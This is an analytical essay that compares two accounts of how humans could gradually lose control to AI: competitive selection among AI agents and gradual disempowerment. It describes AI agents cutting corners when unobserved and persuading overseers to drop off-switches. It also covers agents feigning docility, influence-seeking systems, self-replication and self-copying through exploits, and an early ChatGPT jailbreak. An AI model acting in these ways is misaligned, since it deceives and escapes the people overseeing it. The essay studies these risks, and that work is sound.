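# Competitive selection among AI agents and gradual disempowerment: two accounts of how humans could lose control

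## What are the two arguments, and what does a reader need to know to compare them?

Two arguments describe how people could gradually lose control of the future to artificial intelligence (AI). In both, people hand work and decisions to AI systems bit by bit because doing so is advantageous, and at some point they can no longer take them back. Most discussions of how AI could end human control focus instead on a sudden takeover, in which a capable system deceives the people who run it and then acts against them all at once. The two arguments differ on what goes wrong during the gradual handover.

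The selection argument concerns AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with some independence. Firms and armies compete, and they keep and copy whichever agents help them win. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the agents that spread furthest under this pressure will tend to deceive, gather power and hold only weakly to moral limits. He calls such agents selfish, meaning that they act in ways that spread their own design at human expense, whether or not they intend to. On this argument, careful developers do not remove the problem, because less careful ones can outcompete them.

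The gradual-disempowerment account is about people's place in societal systems, which are large structures such as the economy, the state and culture whose outcomes depend on what many people do. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these systems have served people tolerably well because they could not run without human participation. In their account, that dependence ends once AI can do the work, and people gradually lose influence even if no agent is selfish or hostile and every AI system does exactly what its owner tells it.

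What people should do depends on whether the two accounts describe the same mechanism or two separate ones operating at the same time. If competition drives both, slowing competition might stop both. If they are separate, people could keep losing influence even if engineers succeeded completely in making agents obedient. One could test this by switching off one mechanism in a model and checking whether people still lose influence through the other.

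The two arguments can cover the same event. Hendrycks counts an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless as a common case of selfish behaviour without intent, so even a perfectly obedient program that takes over a clerk's work could qualify. Kulveit and colleagues would treat the same event as a loss of human influence. Comparing the arguments therefore requires defining their terms more precisely than everyday usage does.

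### Selection and its three conditions

Selection is the process by which variants that people copy or keep more often become more common. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, and Hendrycks takes them over for AI:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Fitness here means only how much a variant spreads relative to its rivals, through copying, keeping or imitation.

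None of this requires genes, and retention doesn't even require reproduction. When a company imitates a rival's successful product, it carries the product's traits forward.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an everyday example of competitive selection. Browsers differed in their features, each release built on the one before, and users downloaded some far more than others. Chrome gained users with tabs, extensions and support for video. Microsoft required Internet Explorer for certain websites and kept users from removing it, but web pages increasingly failed to work in it and people left. Microsoft retired it in 2022 and moved to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

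Nobody had to plan that outcome, it didn't depend on browsers having goals, and it was fairly good for users. Selection harms people only when the traits that help a variant spread differ from the traits people want in it. Internet Explorer is a mild example, since it lasted so long partly because users found it hard to remove, which didn't benefit them.

AI agents plausibly meet all three conditions. Developers build new models from older ones, users adapt them to different jobs, and customers adopt some and drop others. But almost any product meets these conditions. Meeting them implies that some selection is happening, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours.

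### The Price equation

A formula makes those further questions precise. George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived it around 1970. Take a population of variants and any trait that one can put a number on. Call the trait *z*, a variant's fitness *w*, and the population's average fitness *w̄*. Then

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\left[\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta z\right]$$

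The change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is the sum of two terms. The first is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. The second is the average change in the trait within lineages, with each lineage weighted by its relative fitness.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to spread more. The other part, the transmission term, includes everything that makes descendants differ from their ancestors. Examples are mutation in organisms and what would be its counterparts in software, such as retraining, patches and redesign.

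Suppose half the agents in use are of a cautious design that cuts corners in 20% of the cases where doing so would be advantageous, and half are of a design that does so in 60%, so the average is 40%. After a year, firms have 0.8 copies for every original agent of the cautious design and 1.2 for every original agent of the other. The cautious design falls to 40% of the population and the average rises to 44%, so the selection term is plus four points. Now suppose developers also retrain both designs so that each cuts corners five points less often. The transmission term is then minus five points, and the average ends at 39%, even though the design that cuts more corners has become more common.

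Evidence that selection favours a bad trait does not show that the trait will become common. That also depends on whether people correct the trait within each lineage faster than selection spreads it, and whether they will keep doing so.

Lewontin's conditions correspond to parts of the formula. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) explains that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait. The term is therefore zero if the trait doesn't vary or has no link to fitness. Retention depends on the transmission term. If every new version started from the old average, whatever its parent was like, the transmission term would cancel the selection term and no change would accumulate.

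Gardner insists that the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to hear exactly this, and that the equation is useful as a general definition of selection. Anyone who applies it must first name the units, the population they belong to, the trait, and what counts as fitness.

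For AI, the choice of units and trait affects which argument the equation describes. With individual agents as the units and selfishness as the trait, it describes the selection argument. It also describes a good part of the gradual-disempowerment account if the units are firms and the trait is the share of decisions they hand to AI, since Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to hand over decisions will lose out to those who give in. This is the starting point of the case for a single mechanism, but the case is incomplete because the equation tracks which firms and agents spread and has no term for what happens to everyone else.

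AI also differs from biology in the transmission term. Mutations in DNA are small and random, whereas an AI system that designs its successor could make large, directed changes in one step. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. Humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power it gets, and the programs design their successors. Without further assumptions, average fitness in this model need not rise. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) shows a different limit, using a formal model in which human control over deployment at some point ends. After that, selection favours the fastest-growing types present, but it cannot produce a type that nobody has introduced.

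### Delegation and human leverage

Delegation here means handing decisions from people to AI systems. A shopkeeper who lets an AI choose suppliers and place orders has handed over decisions, while one who asks it for a sales forecast has handed over only a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into parts, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who answers for the result.

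When one party delegates a task to another, the party doing the task may have different aims and may withhold information. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Much AI safety research tries to solve a version of it, so that an AI agent reliably serves its operator, meaning the person, firm or state it acts for.

Solving it would not guarantee that society at large gets what people want. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by how many human parties and how many AI systems it involves. They argue that the case of one party and one system will not last because, once it works, other people will want a share of the system or a copy of it. They cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a warning, and trace it to the trading algorithms of competing parties. Each program could have been doing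 exactly what its owner wanted. Critch and Krueger present both an optimistic and a pessimistic view of whether people will coordinate in such a world, and they recommend preparing for the harder case without predicting that coordination will fail.

The word "alignment" makes this gap easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues use it for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and apply it to both AI systems and societal systems. An agent that lobbies lawfully and honestly for its firm against a rule most citizens want serves its operator well, but it also makes the state serve the public a little worse.

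Explicit and implicit alignment keep societal systems serving people. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting. Implicit alignment comes from the systems' need for human participation. It depends on human leverage, which is the influence people have because firms, states or cultures need their work, money, consent or cooperation. For example, a strike works because it stops production. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep wage earners healthy and educated, and a general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it.

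Leverage does not depend on anyone's goodwill, and often not on any legal right, so it can disappear without anybody deciding to take it away. People could lose it even before machines can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will first compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts from what people working without AI would have valued, humans lose influence even while they still have jobs.

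Delegation and leverage can also change independently. Investors who let a fund manager choose every share have delegated a great deal but kept their leverage, because they can withdraw their money. A parliament could keep making every formal decision but lose most of its leverage if the agencies that carry out its laws no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

A loss of influence is worse the further it goes. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to secure even basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the loss permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A society that relies heavily on AI but could still take back its decisions is dependent, which is a different and less serious problem.

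### Where the split came from

An earlier paper combined early versions of both arguments. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "whimper" for futures in which an advanced civilisation continues but the things we value slowly vanish from it. He suggested that evolution could cause this by eroding our core values. Humans evolve slowly because their generations are long, he reasoned, but machine intelligences could reproduce almost at once and could also modify themselves. The activities most useful for competing in their world might not be the ones we care about, so anyone who spent resources on unproductive "hobbies" would fall behind those who did not.

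Bostrom already distinguished between the hobbyists owning a shrinking share of growing total wealth, which he expected if property rights were nearly perfect, and the hobbyists dying out, which might happen otherwise. He thought a society could help the hobbyists compete by taxing the non-hobbyists, but only if every rival society did the same. He concluded that the remedy might require a single highest authority, which could be a democratic world government. He offered this reasoning as a suggestive story, not a proof.

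Bostrom's story fully covers selection among competing types and the loss of one's share without an attack. It leaves out human leverage, since the hobbyists in it hold property but Bostrom does not ask whether anyone ever needed them.

The split between the two arguments appears in Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which tells two stories. In one, machine learning makes it far easier to pursue goals that can be measured quickly than goals that can't, such as persuading someone rather than helping them find out what is true, or lowering reported crime rather than preventing crime. Firms, police forces and legislatures end up optimising the measurable proxies, which over time diverge from what people cared about. People do get richer for a while. Reformers sense that something is wrong but cannot say what, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.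 Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over what happens.

His other story is about patterns that expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucracies and growth-obsessed companies do. Training searches through huge numbers of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system seeking influence would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain it. Screening for systems that seem nice would then favour those that are good at seeming nice. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and gave reasons on both sides. If they became entrenched, a shock such as a war or a cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures from which people could not recover. He also allowed for a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored.

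Christiano's measurement story partly matches the gradual-disempowerment account, and his influence-seeking story partly matches the selection argument. His influence-seekers can arise during the training of a single system as well as across an economy, while Hendrycks focuses mainly on competition between firms and between armies. The measurement story differs more from the gradual-disempowerment account. Christiano presented both stories as what happens if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence even where researchers have solved it.

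## How is competition supposed to produce AI agents that sideline humans?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition wears down safety measures. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. His argument only requires the selfish agents to end up doing the most important work, even if most agents are not selfish.

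AI development already seems to meet Lewontin's three conditions, and Hendrycks expects that to continue. There will be many different agents, because AI systems improve gradually and spread as they improve, and because an army, a bank and a private user want different things from them. Later agents will resemble earlier ones even when developers train new models from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks therefore takes it as settled that selection will act on AI, but not how intensely. He expects intense selection if agents change fast, if there are many varied agents, or if economic or international competition is fierce.

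All of this could be true of a market that selects for speed and low prices. An argument that selection makes agents selfish also has to explain why traits that harm people would help an agent spread, and much of that explanation is a story.

### How the handover goes

Hendrycks calls the story hypothetical and far from certain. He contrasts it with a more optimistic one, in which a single trustworthy company discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough that others have little reason to develop a rival. That company's intentions would then shape nearly all agents. He finds this highly improbable. He expects there to be many companies with many agents, and nobody able to decide what agents in general are like.

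In the more likely scenario, AI agents become cheaper and more capable, and firms use them for administration, communications and programming. Employees check the output carefully at first, but when months or years pass without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. Its instructions also get vaguer. Once an AI has produced successful targeted advertisements from detailed descriptions for a year, for example, it is easier to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. An agent with such an open-ended goal needs freedom to act, so firms may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist these changes lose to their competitors.

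Each step makes sense for the firm that takes it. Dropping the checks is probably the riskiest step, and also the easiest to imagine a sensible manager taking. A year without errors is good evidence of how the agent handles the situations that came up that year, but poor evidence of how it handles rare ones, and worse evidence of how it behaves once it can tell that nobody is checking its work.

Nothing so far makes the agents selfish. A firm could delegate everything to agents that never lie or break the law, and this part of the argument would fit the gradual-disempowerment account unchanged. Selfishness comes in because users adapt agents to their own purposes and attach limits, which Hendrycks calls side-constraints, to the agents' goals. A careful firm might use "don't break the law", while a less responsible one might use "don't get caught breaking the law".

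### Why the looser rule can win

An agent with the looser rule can do everything the stricter agent can, plus some things the stricter agent can't. The two usually act alike. They differ only when an illegal option is profitable and unlikely to be discovered, and in those cases the looser agent earns more.

Suppose two firms run the same business with agents that differ only in this rule, and that twenty times a year an illegal shortcut would bring in an extra $50,000. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the fine is $400,000, the expected fine is $20,000. Each shortcut then gains $30,000 on average, so the looser agent earns about $600,000 more a year. If the chance of discovery rises to 15%, the expected fine becomes $60,000, which is more than the shortcut brings in. The looser agent then obeys the law too, provided it judges the odds correctly, and loses its advantage.

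So the looser rule is an advantage only where enforcement is weak enough. A stricter rule can also help a firm, since a supplier might offer better terms if it knows the firm's agent can't cheat. Hendrycks's claim that agents with weaker constraints will "generally" do better therefore depends on undetected cheating being common and profitable.

Hendrycks makes this bet because people will often see what an agent achieved but not how, and they will copy the agents with the best results. Some of those agents will have cheated without anyone noticing. Penalties make this worse in one respect, because they remove the agents that cheat clumsily and leave the ones that cheat only when they are unlikely to be caught. He compares this to human societies, which have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because people inclined that way behave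 well when others are watching.

Other harmful traits could spread without any lawbreaking. A firm is more likely to keep an agent that is closely tied into its daily operations than one that is simple to switch off, because switching off the first would be a serious nuisance. An agent that only appears useful can also win customers, for instance by telling them what they want to hear. An agent that gathers resources and influence may do its job better and so look like a good purchase.

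In the later stages, the agents themselves weaken human control. They persuade their overseers that an easily accessible off-switch threatens reliability, or they become essential to power grids and financial systems. If AI systems also take over the development of new AI systems, people lose much of their say over the next generation. Hendrycks says this could happen very quickly because evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. He imagines AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour and going through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

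Those figures probably overstate the speed, because selection depends on results that show which variants do better. If it takes a month to find out which of two agents runs the better marketing campaign, editing their code a thousand times an hour won't speed up selection for that ability. Selection could be very fast for traits that show up immediately, such as the ability to pass an automated test.

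Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself and soon became strong enough to beat Deep Blue easily, but nobody could tell from the program why it chose its moves. Large language models then showed abilities their makers had not anticipated. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb. Developers gave up transparency for performance, and competition was surely part of the reason. But a system that is harder to inspect is not necessarily more selfish, so this history is better evidence that competition can outweigh safety than that selfish traits will spread.

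### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks takes his idea of selfishness from biology, where it has nothing to do with motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. This behavior evolved because flukes that did it left more descendants, and it requires no intent on the fluke's part.

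He also defines behaviour as selfish if it helps spread the information an agent carries, meaning genes in organisms and code, designs or learned behaviour in AI systems. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder sacrifices itself for the hive, but its sisters and the queen carry much of the same genetic information. The sting helps that information spread, so it is selfish in this sense even though the bee is altruistic as an individual. By the same definition, he classes AI agents as selfish if they are generous to one another but not to people.

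On this definition, the obedient program that takes over a clerk's work is selfish even if it has no concept of humans. Hendrycks's other examples include apps that remove the controls users need to consume less, and AI systems that help researchers build more capable but less understandable successors or help create a company so complicated that only AI can run it. A chatbot that says "ouch!" is also selfish in this sense if that makes people reluctant to delete it.

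Because the argument is so broad, people can apply it without first settling whether machines have intentions. It also covers harms that developers cannot fix by retraining a single agent, such as a society's growing dependence on AI.

But defining selfishness as spreading one's own design at human expense weakens the argument considerably. Fitness means how much a variant spreads, so selection favours agents that spread their own design by definition. The only factual claim is that they do so "at human expense", and that phrase is vague. An AI bookkeeper that takes a clerk's job saves the employer money and may lower prices for customers. By the same standard, the power loom was selfish towards hand weavers. Hendrycks can answer that AI agents, unlike looms and cars, could displace people entirely. That seems right, but then AI is dangerous because it can act and replace people, and calling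 it selfish adds little.

The broad definition also makes it easy to slide from a mild claim to an alarming one. Firms adopt software that saves labour, and in the broad sense this is already selection for selfish AI. But it is almost no evidence about whether selection favours agents that deceive their operators or resist being switched off. Comparing the selection argument with gradual disempowerment therefore means asking where the harm comes from. The selection argument explains harm that comes from an agent's traits, such as its readiness to deceive. If the agent is honest and obedient and people lose out because nobody needs them any more, the broad definition still applies, but gradual disempowerment explains the harm better.

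### Why cooperation might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced plenty of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed, and people often help strangers even when they lose something by it. Selection might therefore produce AI agents that treat people well, but Hendrycks goes through the main ways in which cooperation evolves and argues that most of them would leave humans out.

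One is reciprocity, in which animals and people help those who are likely to help them in return, or help to gain a good reputation. This can work between selfish parties, but only while each has something the other wants. AI agents about as capable as people might find it worthwhile to cooperate with us. Much more capable agents would gain little from it. He compares their relationship with us to ours with ravens, since people rarely cooperate with them. The agents could still have good reasons to reciprocate with each other.

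Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours a gene for helping when

$$r\,b > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so helping spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. (Hendrycks states the rule in words and gets the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the slip.) Between a person and an AI agent, *r* is close to zero and almost no benefit would be large enough. Between two copies of the same agent it is close to one. Kin selection would therefore make agents favour each other over us. One might object that AI systems learn from human writing and so carry a lot of human culture. But they can pass that on to their copies without any living humans, so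 it gives them no reason to keep people around.

Group selection promotes cooperation when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. It would protect people only if mixed groups of humans and AI agents did better than groups of AI agents alone, an advantage Hendrycks doubts would last. It also tends to make groups hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop but vicious towards other troops.

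Human societies have gradually extended moral concern to more groups, and smarter agents might likewise reason their way to treating people well. Hendrycks argues that this requires three things: that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans when AI agents apply them, and that agents which know them will act on them. He mainly challenges the second. A powerful agent that wanted to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds. One that followed Kant might refuse to kill or lie to us but not particularly care whether our lives went well. Even an agent whose principles were good for us could fail to live by them, as people often do.

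Hendrycks may well be right that natural cooperation would fail in a world where AI agents already run most things. His case is much weaker for the period before that. As long as people own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which agents to copy, they have a great deal to offer an agent, and being useful to them is the main way for it to spread. He more or less concedes this when he says reciprocity makes sense as long as humans can benefit AI agents. So the failure of natural cooperation explains why people might not regain control, but it cannot by itself explain how they lose it. His argument also relies on an idea from the gradual-disempowerment account, that people are safe only as long as others need them.

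### Fitness convergence

Hendrycks calls the end point of this process fitness convergence. Suppose some AI agents can edit their own code, including their values. An agent that values beauty or friendship will use some of its resources on them, while one that rewrites itself to value only its own propagation will put everything into propagating. If competition is severe enough, the second kind displaces the first, and the surviving agents' values converge on fitness. Bostrom's hobbyists lose out to their unsentimental competitors for much the same reason.

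Fitness convergence differs from instrumental convergence, a more familiar argument for expecting AI systems to seek power. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that, under instrumental convergence, a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself and gain power because doing so helps with almost any goal. The system's goal can stay the same, whereas under fitness convergence competition removes goals that do not help an agent spread. Competition need not always favour grabbing power. Hendrycks points out that an agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that gives some up to create other agents like itself.

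Fitness convergence needs strong assumptions. Competition has to be, and remain, so intense that agents cannot survive if they divert even a few resources to anything else. An agent with other values could also behave exactly like a fitness maximiser while competition lasts and pursue something like beauty later, and selection would not favour one over the other until their behaviour differed. Evolution shaped humans for a very long time without making most of us care about the number of our descendants above all else. AI agents that can rewrite their own values might converge on fitness faster, but only if something motivates them to do so, or if enough of them change their values at random for selection to act on the differences.

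### Selection under a breeder and selection in the open

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, uses "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes two situations that Hendrycks mostly treats together. In a "breeder" scenario, humans define success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises by itself in an open environment and human control erodes.

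Breeding is already common. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, The Brighter Side of News' summary of the article, mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two methods that improve a language model's instructions through repeated variation and selection. Another project, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. In all these cases, researchers chose the target and could stop the process at any time.

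The ecosystem scenario draws on Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago. Small programs in it copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive parts of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by parasites of the parasites. These programs were far too simple to intend anything, so Tierra is good evidence that cheating can arise from copying and scarcity alone. It is weaker evidence about AI agents in a market, because a program in Tierra only had to get copied, while an agent that firms pay for also has to please a customer.

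The authors consider breeding the less dangerous of the two, but not safe. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that AI evolution looks more like the domestication of animals than like life in the wild. The authors answer that AI breeders select for a different kind of trait. A figure in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates the difference. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping from the farm, but increasing an AI system's cognitive ability, as developers are trying to do, may make it better at deceiving the people in charge of it.

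Breeders also have to judge AI systems by their behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry*, a short response to one of those critics, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that this limits how well anyone can test for rare, catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports this. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs will find no failure about nine times out of ten. If the same agent then does a million runs a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

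They add a general rule from biology that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps a variant escape that control. This is how bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics. But the rule only applies if some variants can already escape and then multiply. If no agent could copy itself without a person's help, agents would not differ in that trait, and the selection term of the Price equation for it would be zero.

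It therefore matters how well AI systems can copy themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April article acknowledged that known agents could not fully self-replicate and that open-ended self-improvement was still confined to sandboxes (isolated test environments). By July, Müller and colleagues were citing experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in computers to copy themselves onto them. The researchers agree that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think they could allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. A copy still needs people to supply power and repair the machines it runs on, and the April article lists self-maintenance as a threshold that AI has not yet crossed.

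### Borrowing code

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) predicts that once AI systems do evolve, they will do so much faster than organisms. Bacteria can avoid waiting for the right random mutation through horizontal gene transfer, in which one lineage picks up a useful gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, from another. According to the paper, a large language model might similarly predict what function it needs to survive and replicate, find code on the internet that performs it, and add the code to itself. The paper also compares this to cancer, which reuses developmental programs that the body's genome already contains.

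AI systems could also pass on what they learn. A developer or an agent can save an improvement into the next version of a model, whereas animals cannot pass on practised skills through their genes. Engineers already merge the parameters of several models into one and share adapters, small add-on modules that change a model's behaviour.

AI agents that can borrow code by searching for it and installing it could introduce new types of AI themselves. That would weaken one of the more reassuring results about AI evolution, which is that selection cannot produce a type nobody has introduced in the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*.

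However, this scenario doesn't explain where the drive to replicate comes from, which the evolutionary argument was supposed to do. A model that looks for code to help it replicate must already be trying to replicate, so borrowing code only speeds up a lineage that already tends to spread itself. The scenario is still possible, because a person could give an agent the goal of replicating, or an agent could copy itself as a step in some ordinary task, such as keeping a service running when a server fails.

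### Danger before human-level intelligence

The three authors think evolving AI could do serious harm well before it matches or surpasses human intelligence, the level that much of the debate about AI risk concerns. Quillette quotes their claim that it "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point". Their favourite example is the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. People also have weak spots, including an appetite for sugar, and language models can already exploit the human desire for affection and attention.

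AI systems could also do harm without manipulating anyone. Cyanobacteria, the microbes whose photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen, made much of the planet hostile to earlier life. The authors argue that AI systems similarly use resources people need, and that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert some that are vital to us. An earlier article, *Robot Evolution*, similarly argued that evolving robots with the intelligence of an animal could do significant harm because they have physical bodies, and that large numbers of them might cooperate as ants do.

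These examples show that a thing can be dangerous without being clever. They are weaker evidence about how likely a fairly simple AI lineage would be to survive once people tried to get rid of it. People have rarely managed to eradicate harmful organisms, and Quillette notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease they have eradicated. An AI lineage may be easier to eradicate than a virus, though, because it needs data centres to run.

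The paper's largest claim, made with some caution, is that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution, comparable to the step from single-celled to multicellular life. Open Forum is more doubtful, because the trends the paper cites, such as growing complexity and groups of agents that act as a unit, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. The case that evolvable AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether it counts as a major transition.

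Müller and colleagues recommend "restrained confidence" about any prediction of timing. Their call for immediate regulation rests largely on the precautionary principle, which says that people should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The principle can justify acting early, but it isn't evidence that the ecosystem scenario is likely. They also cite Hendrycks in support, so the two warnings are not fully independent.

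It would help to know when a system has left the breeder's control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking any deployment of AI agents for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting or retraining itself.
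- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, market performance or success at evading controls.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or a cloud account.

A chatbot that forgets every conversation and cannot start a copy of itself lacks most of these properties. An agent that keeps a memory, rewrites its own instructions and rents computing power to run more instances could have all five. It could have all five even if a person still approves every new copy, because the list covers only whether selection acts on the agents, not who does the selecting.

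## Is choosing AI products the same as natural selection?

Lewontin's three conditions can be met whether nature or people do the selecting. They are met when deer evolve to run faster because wolves catch the slow ones, and when cows come to give more milk because farmers breed from the best milkers. The main objection to the selection argument is based on this difference in who selects. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the conditions but deny that it will therefore tend to produce selfish agents. People decide which AI systems to build, release and keep, and selection by people has often made animals gentler.

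The two philosophers think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which covers selection by farmers as well as by wolves. He then bases his predictions about AI agents on what evolves in the wild, where nobody selects with a purpose. If they are right, the step from "selection acts on AI" to "selection makes AI selfish" needs a separate argument.

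### More and less Darwinian processes

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, with textbook cases at one end and marginal ones at the other. Most computer viruses are marginal because some spread more than others but they don't mutate. Empires are marginal too, because some grow at the expense of others without clearly reproducing.

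| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | Current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Plentiful mutation and recombination, with no regard to what would be useful | Mostly deliberate changes by developers, with some random search |
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Near perfect for copies of a finished model, but a successor can differ greatly |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth: small changes have small effects on success | Mixed: a small change to a model's parameters usually does little, but one wrong line of code can stop a program working |
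| Reproductive specialisation | Separate reproductive cells, as in animals | Loosely similar: developers copy the stored model, not each running instance |
| Dependence of success on the individual's own traits | Strong | Partial: quality matters, but so do price, marketing and what comes preinstalled |
| Route of inheritance | Vertical, from a few parents | Often horizontal: firms borrow from each other, especially from open models |
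| Size of steps | Mostly small | Often large, including redesign from scratch |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | Strong: people plan many of the changes and choose which systems survive |

Boudry and Friederich argue explicitly for where AI falls on inheritance, step size and direction. They criticize Hendrycks for never saying where AI's variation will come from. The other entries are rougher judgements based on how developers build and sell models.

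On most of these dimensions, a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer. The philosophers say that a process is less Darwinian when lineages share improvements freely, because it becomes unclear what descends from what. But bacteria share genes this way, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. If one firm found that a manipulative sales agent was profitable, its competitors could copy the technique without waiting for that agent's descendants to displace their own agents. Large steps could also produce a dangerous agent sooner than small ones.

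So the objection depends almost entirely on direction, which the philosophers also consider the most important dimension. They distinguish between directing variation and directing selection, and give more weight to selection. A plant breeder can irradiate seeds to cause random mutations and still get the crop she wanted, because she decides which plants to keep.

### Breeding for docility

Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are firmly domesticated so far. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

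Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and owners often kill dogs that attack people or prevent them from breeding. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. AI companies likewise try to weed out systems that seem deceptive or power-seeking, which puts those systems at a disadvantage.

The philosophers argue that calling the dogs selfish from their genes' point of view explains nothing. One could say that cocker spaniel genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly floppy ears. The philosophers grant that this isn't strictly wrong, but they point out that we already know people like floppy ears. Their argument works well against Hendrycks's broadest uses of "selfish", because customers' wishes already explain why a cheap and useful program spreads.

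Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Breeding produces docility only if the breeders want it and can recognise it. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal without losing control of their reproduction.

An AI agent that understands how people are selecting it could make its selfishness hard to detect by pretending to be docile. The philosophers answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain how selfishness evolved. A truly Darwinian account would need agents to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against the trait. The philosophers know of no good reason to expect that.

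This fairly answers anyone who says the selfishness comes from evolution. It is less reassuring about AI, because hidden motives could also come from ordinary training, as in Christiano's influence-seeking story. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian, which is reasonable for their purpose.

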